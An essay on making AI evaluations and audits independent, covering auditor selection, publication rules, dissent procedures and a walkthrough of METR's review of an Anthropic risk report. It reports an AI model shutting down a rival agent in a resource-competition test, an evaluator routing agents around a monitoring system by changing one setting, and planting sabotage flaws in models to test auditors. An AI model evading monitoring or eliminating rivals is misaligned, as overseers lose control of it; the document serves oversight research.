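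Even that could overstate the bias if companies sponsor trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this problem with psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs but had different sponsors. A drug still looked substantially more effective when its maker had paid for the trial. Visible differences between the trials didn't explain the gap, but the failure to publish some results was an important factor. Oostrom suggests that registering trials before they start may overcome the bias, because missing results are then easier to notice.

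Sharing the cost with other funders may help too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. However, the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways, so the funding may not have caused the difference.

Industry funding doesn't always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs, and those without industry funding reported larger benefits. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies concluded in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of 28 others, though chance could explain the difference. Readers can therefore look for a sponsor's influence by comparing a report's conclusion with its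 own data.

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, usually charge the borrowers whose debt they rate. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of this arrangement. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of securities made from bundles of loans. The team that monitored ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and differences between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. An AI auditor could likewise separate the staff who judge a model from those who win contracts.

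In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for ratings upfront. After that, an issuer could no longer withhold payment for a rating it disliked, but it could still give its next contract to a more generous agency.

### Five ways to arrange an AI audit

The table compares the Gujarat experiment with five arrangements for AI. The White House accord has adopted the first of the five.

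| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Who rechecks its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw among certified firms | A central pool | The regulator, by decertifying it | Engineering colleges |
| Auditor hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | Nobody in particular |
| Licensed private verifier | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer | The developer, unless the law prevents it; the government can revoke the licence | The government can order another assessment |
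| Common fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | The fund | Not settled |
| Liability insurance | An insurer that the developer chooses | The insurer, from premiums | The insurer | Nobody, until an accident |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | Political superiors | Sometimes a foreign institute |

### Auditors hired by developers

Brundage and colleagues accept that developers hire most auditors today and propose stricter rules for audits that make stronger claims. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

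| Assurance level | Time and cost | Who audits | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One organisation or small team that discloses its conflicts of interest | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Accredited organisations with varied income and breaks between working for developers and auditing them | Long-running concealment and secret training runs |
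| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Several accredited auditors, none dependent on one client, with an oversight body that can inspect the audit | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated |

At every level, they want auditors to avoid holding shares in the company and to keep auditing separate from consulting. They also want a limit on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other industries set this limit at 10% or 15%, which may be unworkable for AI because an auditor that worked only for the accord's six signatories, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its income from each client.

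A company could follow all these rules and still choose the most lenient auditor that met them. The auditor might be sincere, like the researchers whom drug companies funded because they already preferred a quick test of heart drugs. Brundage and colleagues also recognised that an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on its findings may still worry about the next contract. They called for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors, but didn't recommend one, because there was so little evidence about which works best.

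The strictest independence rules apply only at levels 3 and 4, which need monitoring technology that doesn't exist yet. Assigning an auditor requires no new technology, so a level 1 audit could already use a randomly assigned one if enough qualified auditors were available.

### Licensed private verifiers

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft US bill from June that would have made large developers retain "independent verification organizations". The director of CAISI would have licensed and overseen them. A successor introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

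The verification rules cover only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the findings.

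The bill would also give verifiers a reason to report inadequate safeguards. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This threat may be remote, because poor safeguards might not cause a visible accident for years. The bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, because a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

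The largest gap is that the bill's section on verification has no rule against a developer replacing a critical verifier with a friendlier one. Congress could close much of this gap by requiring the developer to wait until the end of a fixed term to replace a verifier, or get the Under Secretary's consent.

The bill's standard also leaves room for leniency. Safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but nobody can measure those benefits precisely. A verifier that wanted to please a developer could estimate them generously.

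Political capture is possible too. Every verifier would depend for its licence on an Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. An administration that wanted reassuring reports could pressure all the verifiers at once, and one feuding with a developer could encourage alarming reports. As an outside check, the bill would have the head of Congress's audit office report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

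AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to all of these proposals because developers would choose and pay their verifiers. It notes that Connecticut has already enacted a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court. Such a certificate is valuable to a company even if it was easy to earn, so the scheme rewards lenient verifiers.

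### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a fund that would select and pay assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million for the leading companies at the time. That could pay for at most 10 to 50 level 2 audits, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate.

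The plan breaks the direct commercial tie between an assessor and the company it assesses, but industry would still have some influence. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start the fund, and companies could help decide who qualifies as an assessor. Developers might also reduce their contributions after unwelcome reports, unless the law required them to pay.

A fund also creates a risk of shared capture, because every assessor would depend on it. Suppose the fund has a 10% chance of being captured and an auditor hired by a developer has a 30% chance. A single reassuring verdict from the fund's assessor is then stronger evidence than one from the auditor, with a likelihood ratio of 4.8 instead of 2.5. But if five assessors agree, the fund's chance of capture would have to be below about 0.6% for their agreement to be as strong as that of five auditors whose risks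 of capture are independent. This comparison overstates the strength of the auditors' agreement if the same developer hired all five, since they too share an influence. Some assessors should get their money and access from outside the fund so that agreement is more informative.

### Insurance instead of hired auditors

AI Frontiers would prefer to require developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would have to pay if it underestimated a risk, so it would have its own reason to want an accurate assessment. Brundage and colleagues also see insurers as natural clients for auditors.

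A similar arrangement has worked for simpler machines. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. This was the beginning of the inspection bodies now known as TÜV. Koivula and Tlaie think AI is much harder to insure, because a failure in a widely used system could cause damage around the world at once, while a boiler explosion was local.

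An insurer can also lose no more than it owns. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, and its insurer has $5 billion. The average yearly damage is $500 million, but the insurer's average loss is at most $5 million, so it would have little financial reason to pay for an assessment that matched the size of the danger. Developers could also shop for the cheapest cover, and an insurer that ignored rare disasters could offer low prices for years before anyone proved it wrong.

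Insurance looks more promising for harms that are frequent enough to price, such as faulty advice or leaked data. An insurer's favourable assessment of those risks would give a hospital manager good evidence about them, but little evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

### Government testing

A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees, but it depends on its political superiors and, where testing is voluntary, on the developer's willingness to hand over a model.

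Governments might do more good by rechecking private audits than by trying to test everything themselves. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings were barred from auditing the same plants, so they had no commercial reason to please them. A government institute could similarly choose a random fifth of private audits and repeat their main tests. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worldwide specialised in outside assessment of the most advanced AI, more than 100 of them technical staff at the UK institute. Even a small programme of repeat tests would use a noticeable share of the available experts.

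The benefit of a second evaluator would depend on keeping its interests separate from the first's. A second reassuring verdict would add little if a government that wants the developer to succeed can influence both evaluators.

### The case for letting developers choose

Developers have good reasons to want a say in who examines them. A randomly assigned auditor might not know how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and an incompetent audit could be worse than none. But many of the best-qualified people have worked for developers or still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees contribute to narrow technical parts of an audit, but not lead it.

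Audits also create a security risk, because every auditor with deep access could leak a model or carry one company's secrets to another. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry resisted the June draft's auditing and data-sharing requirements.

An auditor who already knows the company can also work faster, which matters when a developer changes its models every few weeks. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that assignments of more than a year may be better where auditors need a long time to learn a client's books. According to AI Frontiers, supporters of private verifiers add that competing firms can update their standards faster than legislators can.

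Competition might also reward honesty, since an auditor with a bad reputation reassures nobody. Even in Gujarat there was some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more, but this was not enough to stop the widespread false reporting under the old system.

These arguments support limiting who can be an auditor more than they support letting the developer make the final choice. A regulator could approve a list of competent, security-cleared auditors, let developers object to particular ones for stated reasons, and then choose at random. Gujarat's draw used only certified firms, and 42 firms were working there in the first year. Some specialised areas of AI may have only one or two suitable evaluators, so a draw would change little there.

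Until there are more, fixed terms may be a more practical protection. An auditor that the developer can't dismiss for three years has less to fear from giving it bad news. But three years inside one company also gives the auditor more time to adopt its outlook.

### Pollution is easier to recheck than AI risk

The Gujarat results show how much incentives can affect auditors, but the size of the improvement may not carry over to AI. Many Gujarat auditors seem to have invented readings, and there is no comparable evidence of invented results from AI evaluators. Reforms that stop fabrication may do less to stop evaluators from choosing favorable tests or interpreting results generously. The cleaner water also depended on a regulator that punished the worst polluters, whereas the White House accord has no legal penalties. Roughly 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no audit in a typical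 year under either system.

The repeat readings worked because the colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment. A second team can similarly repeat a test that counts completed hacking tasks, as long as the developer keeps the tested version of the model available. Honestly measured results will still vary a little, as the US centre's two scores for GLM-5.2 did, and an accuracy bonus would have to allow for that.

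A judgement that catastrophe is unlikely can't be checked against a measurement, as a pollution report can. A second team can review the reasoning but can only offer another opinion. Paying auditors to agree with that opinion could do harm, because they would learn to predict what the reviewers thought. Their verdicts would then match the reviewers' more often without becoming more accurate.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by Rahman, in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a regulator could ask one team to train a model with a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to sabotage certain code, and give it to auditors among ordinary models. The regulator would know which model had the planted flaw, so it could score auditors on both missed flaws and false alarms. The scores would cover only flaws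 that people know how to plant, and an auditor who scored well could still be too lenient about a real model whose developer was paying for the audit.

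## Rules that protect publication and dissent

An honest, independently chosen auditor does the public little good if nobody outside the company sees its report. An institute's staff may also know about a danger that their superiors leave out of its reports. Other fields have rules against both problems, and some of these rules are old enough that there is evidence of how well they work.

### Registering an evaluation before it starts

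The best evidence for registration comes from medicine. Drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration the plans and results of the trials they use to support a new drug. Erick Turner and colleagues, in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), compared those files with the journal articles. The agency had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made the drug look effective, and 3 appeared as failures. A doctor who relied on journals would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them apparently successful.

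Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. In 2000, researchers began registering such trials and naming their main outcome in advance. Of the 30 trials before then, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 after. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary treatment had also improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

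An AI evaluation could follow the same steps:

1. Before testing, the evaluator files a plan with an outside registry. The plan names the version of the model, the question, the tests that will decide the answer and the date when a report is due.
2. The registry publishes the plan. If the model is still secret, it publishes only the fact that an evaluation has begun.
3. On the due date, the evaluator publishes either the report or a notice that there won't be one.
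4. Readers compare the report with the plan to see whether the evaluator dropped a test or changed what counted as a pass.

An evaluator who must keep the plan secret can publish a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the document. The hash doesn't reveal the plan, but once the plan is public, anyone can use the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. The registry should also show how many plans each evaluator has filed. Otherwise someone could file twenty and reveal only the one that turned out well.

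*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses a weaker rule for evaluators who work inside a company. The developer could still block the findings, but the public would learn the purpose and dates of the review. A missing report would then be good reason for suspicion. The paper also warns that disclosing only that a review took place could create a false sense of security, if people assume the reviewer was satisfied.

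Registration can't reveal an evaluation that a developer never commissioned. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers may be more willing to invite reviewers when they expect favorable results, and recommend continuous assessment with public reports at least every quarter, so that developers don't choose when they are assessed.

### Publishing without approval

Under their proposal, the evaluator first gives the developer its full findings in private. The developer has a limited time to point out factual errors and ask for redactions. The evaluator keeps control of the text and publishes it, telling readers whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. The developer then publishes its own response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for rejecting the others.

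How well a rule protects publication depends largely on what the developer may redact. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed limiting redactions to material that is sensitive for security, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. He would not let a developer remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The commercial category still leaves a lot of room, because evidence that a model is unsafe is highly commercially sensitive. Even so, these limits are tighter than the terms of the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement.

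A good redaction note also indicates whether the missing material would change the reader's estimate, and in which direction. If the note reads "The company removed two paragraphs on how to evade its monitoring, and our conclusion doesn't depend on them," readers can keep their estimate. If it reads "The company removed evidence that made us more worried than this report can show," they should revise it, even though the note reveals no secret. Readers can't tell which case applies if the note discloses only that redactions took place.

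The Illinois audit law will also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish summaries of their audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A summary gives the auditor's conclusions but may omit the evidence needed to judge whether they are right.

### Audit cards and the AEF-1 standard

A published report may still leave out the conditions under which the evaluator worked. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard section describing these conditions. It covers six topics, and for each the evaluator should justify its choices, state its assumptions and acknowledge its limitations.

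Researchers scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers, non-profits and the UK institute. A report got 2 points for covering a topic thoroughly, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out.

| Topic | What a reader should learn | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the evaluator tested, and when the result will be out of date | 1.25 |
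| Method | How the tests worked and what the scores mean | 1.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how to report a mistake | 1.10 |
| Auditor | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Access | What the evaluator could see, and how much time and computing power it had | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose the evaluator and who paid | 0.15 |

The two lowest scores are for the topics that matter most in judging capture. Only seven of the 20 reports included any information about access and resources, only three included any about selection and pay, and none covered either topic thoroughly. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report could earn full marks by stating that nobody had reviewed it. Practice has since improved, at least at METR, whose 2026 reports describe its access and the developer's rights in detail.

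Nobody has yet shown that readers judge evaluations better when they have an audit card. Disclosure helps only when someone discounts the report because of it. The Gujarat experiment suggests some caution, because the regulator knew that the plants chose their auditors and the false readings continued anyway.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, goes beyond disclosure. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, and METR staff helped to write it. The Forum has since set out conditions for evaluators who work inside companies. According to Charnock and colleagues' summary, these evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose their conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the result.

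Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator seems to conflict with the condition on commercial ties. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic chose Accenture and will pay it directly for the work. The two firms have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture may still do careful work, but a voluntary standard can't stop a developer from picking an evaluator that doesn't meet it.

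### Keeping secrets without hiding conclusions

Developers object that deep access and free publication would together put safeguards and trade secrets at risk.

Some findings are dangerous to publish, but only for a short time. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The system checked only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so anyone could route an agent around it by changing a single setting. Anthropic fixed another flaw, which had left some agents' activity unmonitored, within 24 hours of METR finding it. Publishing such a flaw before it is fixed would be reckless, but fixing it often removes most of the reason for secrecy.

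Some evaluation details remain dangerous to publish. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to explain why they built a test, which risks it covers and where its results apply. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, the Canadian institute would still withhold test data on weapons and hacking, and insights into how to defeat safeguards. Readers can judge most evaluations without this information.

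Evaluators can also reduce the risk of leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Working in the developer's office on its computers reduces the risk further, but also makes it easier for the developer to watch the evaluator.

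*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators have secrets too. Test questions are the obvious example. Google has run a pilot in which, according to MINT Research, the company could not see the evaluator's prompts.

When evidence is too sensitive to publish, a second body could review it in confidence. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a tiered system in which an oversight body gets the full report and the public gets a shorter one. That body could compare the two and announce whether the public version fairly represents the full report. Readers would still have to trust the oversight body, but if it were truly separate from the evaluator, a developer would have to influence both to mislead the public.

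### Formal dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

An evaluator's report can also hide disagreement among the people who wrote it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries to bring such disagreement into the open through its differing professional opinion procedure. An NRC history dates the procedure to around 1976, apparently after staff had taken technical concerns to the public.

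*Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's two main procedures for staff dissent. Everyone who formally reviews a draft document signs a block that records approval or "non-concurrence". Someone who refuses to approve fills in a form, and the agency must reply in writing. Staff who had no part in the review, or who dislike the reply, can file a differing professional opinion. A panel, usually including one member from a list the dissenter proposes, then examines the opinion. A senior manager decides the case, and the dissenter can appeal.

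Michael Peck, a former inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, used the procedure in 2013 to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his argument in 2014, but the procedure was still useful to outsiders because the agency published the case file and they could read both sides.

Staff know about these procedures but many don't trust them. The NRC's inspector general surveys the workforce every few years, and 2,981 people took part in 2012.

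| NRC staff survey, 2012 | Share |
|---|---|
| Knew about the two procedures | 91% |
| Would be willing to use them | 69% |
| Thought the agency's climate let people take the truth up the chain of command without fear | 61% |
| Thought using the differing-opinion procedure would harm their careers | 18% |

Lochbaum, who then worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the agency, compared these figures with a survey at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The NRC had kept that plant closed in late 2003 because its owner had not done enough to restore a safety culture. There, 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns and 21% suspected that management would tolerate retaliation. The questions differed, so the resemblance is only rough, but the NRC was demanding a better safety culture from the plant than it could show in its own offices. Lochbaum also concluded that 39% of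 NRC staff did not believe they could tell their superiors the truth, though some of them may just have been unsure.

The people who had used the procedures were gloomier. According to Utility Dive, everyone who answered a 2016 survey of users felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion. Very few people answered, though, and those who felt mistreated had more reason to respond. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture* quotes a focus group in which one employee described an unwritten rule that "you will not — not concur".

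The NRC's own study, released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found no conclusive evidence that reprisals were widespread, but it did find that fear of them might keep people quiet. Someone who loses a training place after dissenting may wrongly blame the dissent, but colleagues who hear the story will still be more careful. Former commissioners and staff discussed how to improve the procedure as recently as June 2025, at a workshop held by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025).

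These surveys measure trust, and no comparable figure exists for how many accidents the procedures prevented. The procedures' most transferable feature is inexpensive to copy. A government AI institute could end each published assessment with a list of the reviewers who approved it and those who did not, along with the dissenters' reasons and the institute's reply. Staff who feared for their jobs might all sign, so unanimous approval would prove little, but a minister would find a recorded objection much harder to deny.

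### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Some institutions appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority whatever they personally believe. This spares real dissenters the risk of speaking up, but it seems to work less well than sincere dissent. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth et al., 2001) compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone had the job of arguing the same position. Groups with an assigned advocate either knew that the advocate agreed with the position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know the advocate's view.

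The sincere dissenter prompted people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three devil's advocates did. One of those advocates believed the argument, so the role itself seems to have weakened the effect. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more support for the view they already held. They may have felt that they had considered the alternatives because they had listened politely to an opponent.

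The experiments used short discussions among people with nothing at stake, and measured the quality of their thinking, not whether they reached the truth. They are still a reason to be unimpressed when a developer reports that an internal team "challenged" its safety case, because the challenge may be less useful if nobody on the team believed it. A manager who wants sincere dissent could ask staff in confidence who disagrees with the safety case, then give a volunteer from that group the time and data to argue against it.

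### What whistleblower laws cover

If an institution ignores an employee's dissent, the employee may have to raise it outside the institution. Three measures deal directly with AI, and they differ in whom they protect and which disclosures they cover.

| Measure | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to act | In force since January 2026 |
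| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Covers the AI Act from August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Supervisors, federal authorities and Congress | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |

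SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law doesn't protect contractors or engineers outside the safety team. It also counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who learned that a chatbot was giving dangerous medical advice to one person at a time would have to rely on other laws.

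The EU directive covers more people and is the only one of the three that protects some disclosures to the public. An employee can go public if the authorities fail to act within three months (six in some cases), or if there is imminent danger. The employer must then prove that any punishment had another cause. But the directive covers only breaches of law, so it doesn't help someone who reports a serious danger that the AI Act permits. It probably offers little to staff in California, where much of the testing takes place.

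The US bill would fill several of these gaps. It would cover dangers that no law forbids, and stop companies from using employment contracts to make employees waive the protection. Dismissed employees could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

None of the three names an outside evaluator as someone an employee can safely speak to. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissed safety staff was partly about conversations of that kind. Charnock and colleagues also want protection for evaluators, so that those who report a serious danger to the authorities do not face retaliation from the developer or their own employer.

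Legal protection has a mixed record. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Among the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed. Financial rewards made a visible difference. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. None of the three AI measures offers a reward. But a reward could attract weak or exaggerated claims, which are harder to screen out in AI safety than in billing fraud.

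### Safe harbour for outside researchers

Researchers with no contract may have to break a developer's terms of use to find out whether its model's safeguards work, and the developer could close their accounts or sue. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that many researchers therefore don't report the flaws they find. Others tell only one developer, although the same flaw may affect several.

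A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to punish good-faith research. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* introduced a 2024 open letter in which a group of researchers called for one. They asked for legal protection from lawsuits and technical protection from account suspensions. The idea comes from computer security, where the US government's cybersecurity agency already advises organisations to treat good-faith research as authorised.

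The safe harbour works only if someone other than the developer can decide what counts as good faith. A researcher who publishes instructions for making a weapon shouldn't be protected. But if the developer alone judges each case, it can excuse researchers who find small flaws and sue one who finds a large flaw. A safe harbour also lets outsiders test the public version of a model without fear, but it gives them no extra access, so they still can't test the unreleased version.

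### Asking experts what they privately think

Surveys can reveal a suppressed consensus without requiring anyone to dissent publicly, if people believe that their answers are anonymous. That confidence is hard to achieve in a small field. When the NRC released its study of reprisals, it removed the statistics on people who had used its dissent procedures, because there were so few that readers might have identified them. AI evaluation has only a few hundred specialists, and a question about one developer's model might concern only a dozen of them.

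A technique called randomised response protects people even from the person running the survey. Each expert privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If 60 out of 100 say "yes", about 50 of those answers came from the coin, leaving about 10 from the 50 or so who answered truthfully. About 20% of the experts therefore believe "yes", but no single "yes" reveals what that expert thinks. The estimate is less precise, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

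Even an honest majority can be wrong when only a few people have the relevant knowledge. *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, 2017) describes a method that asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, many Americans wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect others to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to say Philadelphia. Harrisburg therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the method picks it even if most people vote for Philadelphia.

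Suppose 100 specialists say whether an AI agent could evade a developer's monitoring. Forty say "yes", perhaps because they know of an obscure flaw, and predict that 25% of the group will say so. The other sixty say "no" and predict that 10% will say "yes". The average prediction is 16% (0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 10%). Since 40% actually said "yes", it is the surprisingly popular answer, although the majority said "no".

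Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about 21% fewer errors than a simple majority vote. These questions had known answers and nobody had a reason to lie about them, which is not true of a question about an employer's safety record.

Fear can reverse the result. If 30 of the 40 who know about the flaw answer "no" to protect themselves, only 10% of the group says "yes", which is below the predicted 16%, so the method picks "no". It would still pick "yes" if only 20 of them lied. It would also do better if the specialists expected the lying and lowered their predictions. A survey could therefore ask for two predictions, one of what colleagues will say and one of what they really believe. A large gap between the two would suggest suppression, though people can imagine a silent majority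 that doesn't exist.

The method can also favor cranks. Suppose 3% of biologists deny that HIV causes AIDS, and the rest, who never meet such people, predict 1%. Even if the deniers predict 10%, the average prediction is only about 1.3%, so denial counts as surprisingly popular. The method assumes that people in the minority hold their view because of evidence the majority lacks. A surprising result is therefore a good reason to ask the minority what they know, but not to believe them before they answer.

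### Repeating evaluations in other countries

Evaluators in other countries, with other funders, can check a result without relying on anyone's courage to dissent. Governments already have part of what this requires. NAAIMES (2026), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together the European Union and nine countries, including Kenya and Japan, to work on shared methods for measuring what advanced AI can do.

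Shared methods make results easier to compare, but they also lead evaluators to repeat the same mistakes. Joint exercises have a similar weakness if one member supplies the model, the computers and the tasks. Adan and colleagues therefore propose that each participant lead at least one area of testing and get direct access to the model under written terms that last several years. The public record doesn't show how long Kenya's access lasted in the exercise it joined, or whether Kenya could renew that access.

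A more convincing replication would keep the evaluators apart until both had finished. The developer would preserve the exact version of the model. A second institute, under a different government and with a separate budget, would choose some of its own tasks and register its plan before seeing the first institute's results. If their results differed, the two could exchange test records to look for the reason. One might have given the model more time or used a weaker prompt.

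A second evaluation by another country's institute doesn't ensure independence if the developer can refuse both institutes access, or if one foundation funds evaluators in several countries. Foreign institutes can already check open-weight models without permission. For closed models, they need a right of access that the developer can't withdraw, which Britain found in September that it didn't have.

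## Weighing one AI evaluation step by step

On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's latest risk report. The review reassures readers about the risk and criticises the evidence for it, so a reader has to decide how much weight each part deserves. These steps can be used for any AI evaluation, preferably after writing down some starting odds:

1. Split the verdict into separate claims.
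2. For each claim, ask whether the evaluator had the skill to judge it and could observe what it needed.
3. List everyone who could reward or punish the evaluator.
4. Mark which findings those people would have wanted and which they wouldn't.
5. Find out what anyone removed, and from which document.
6. Look for evaluators who don't depend on the same people.
7. Choose a range for c, the probability of capture, and calculate how far each finding should shift the odds.

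### What Anthropic claimed and what METR concluded

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models it had on 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, as "low", up from "very low" in February. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* links the change to tests designed to bring out dangerous tendencies. In one test, several AI agents competed for resources, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

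Most of the eight claims in Anthropic's case concern what the models could do in secret, whether they are misaligned, and whether safeguards would prevent the harm. Its confidence in them varies. It considers it "very unlikely" that a model has a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all its behaviour. If a model did have one, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

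Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote METR's review, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended. They said the report was "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

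A short summary can easily lose most of this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, uses the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", which is accurate but leaves out why METR thought the risk was low and how unsure it was.

### What METR could observe

| Finding | What METR had to go on | Would Anthropic have welcomed it? |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was low | Anthropic's internal report | Yes |
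| Limited capabilities were the main reason | The internal report, read by people who test such capabilities | Partly |
| The report couldn't confidently rule out misalignment | The full internal report | No |
| METR's methods might miss a higher risk | METR's knowledge of its own methods | No |
| Monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested | Examples in the internal report | No |

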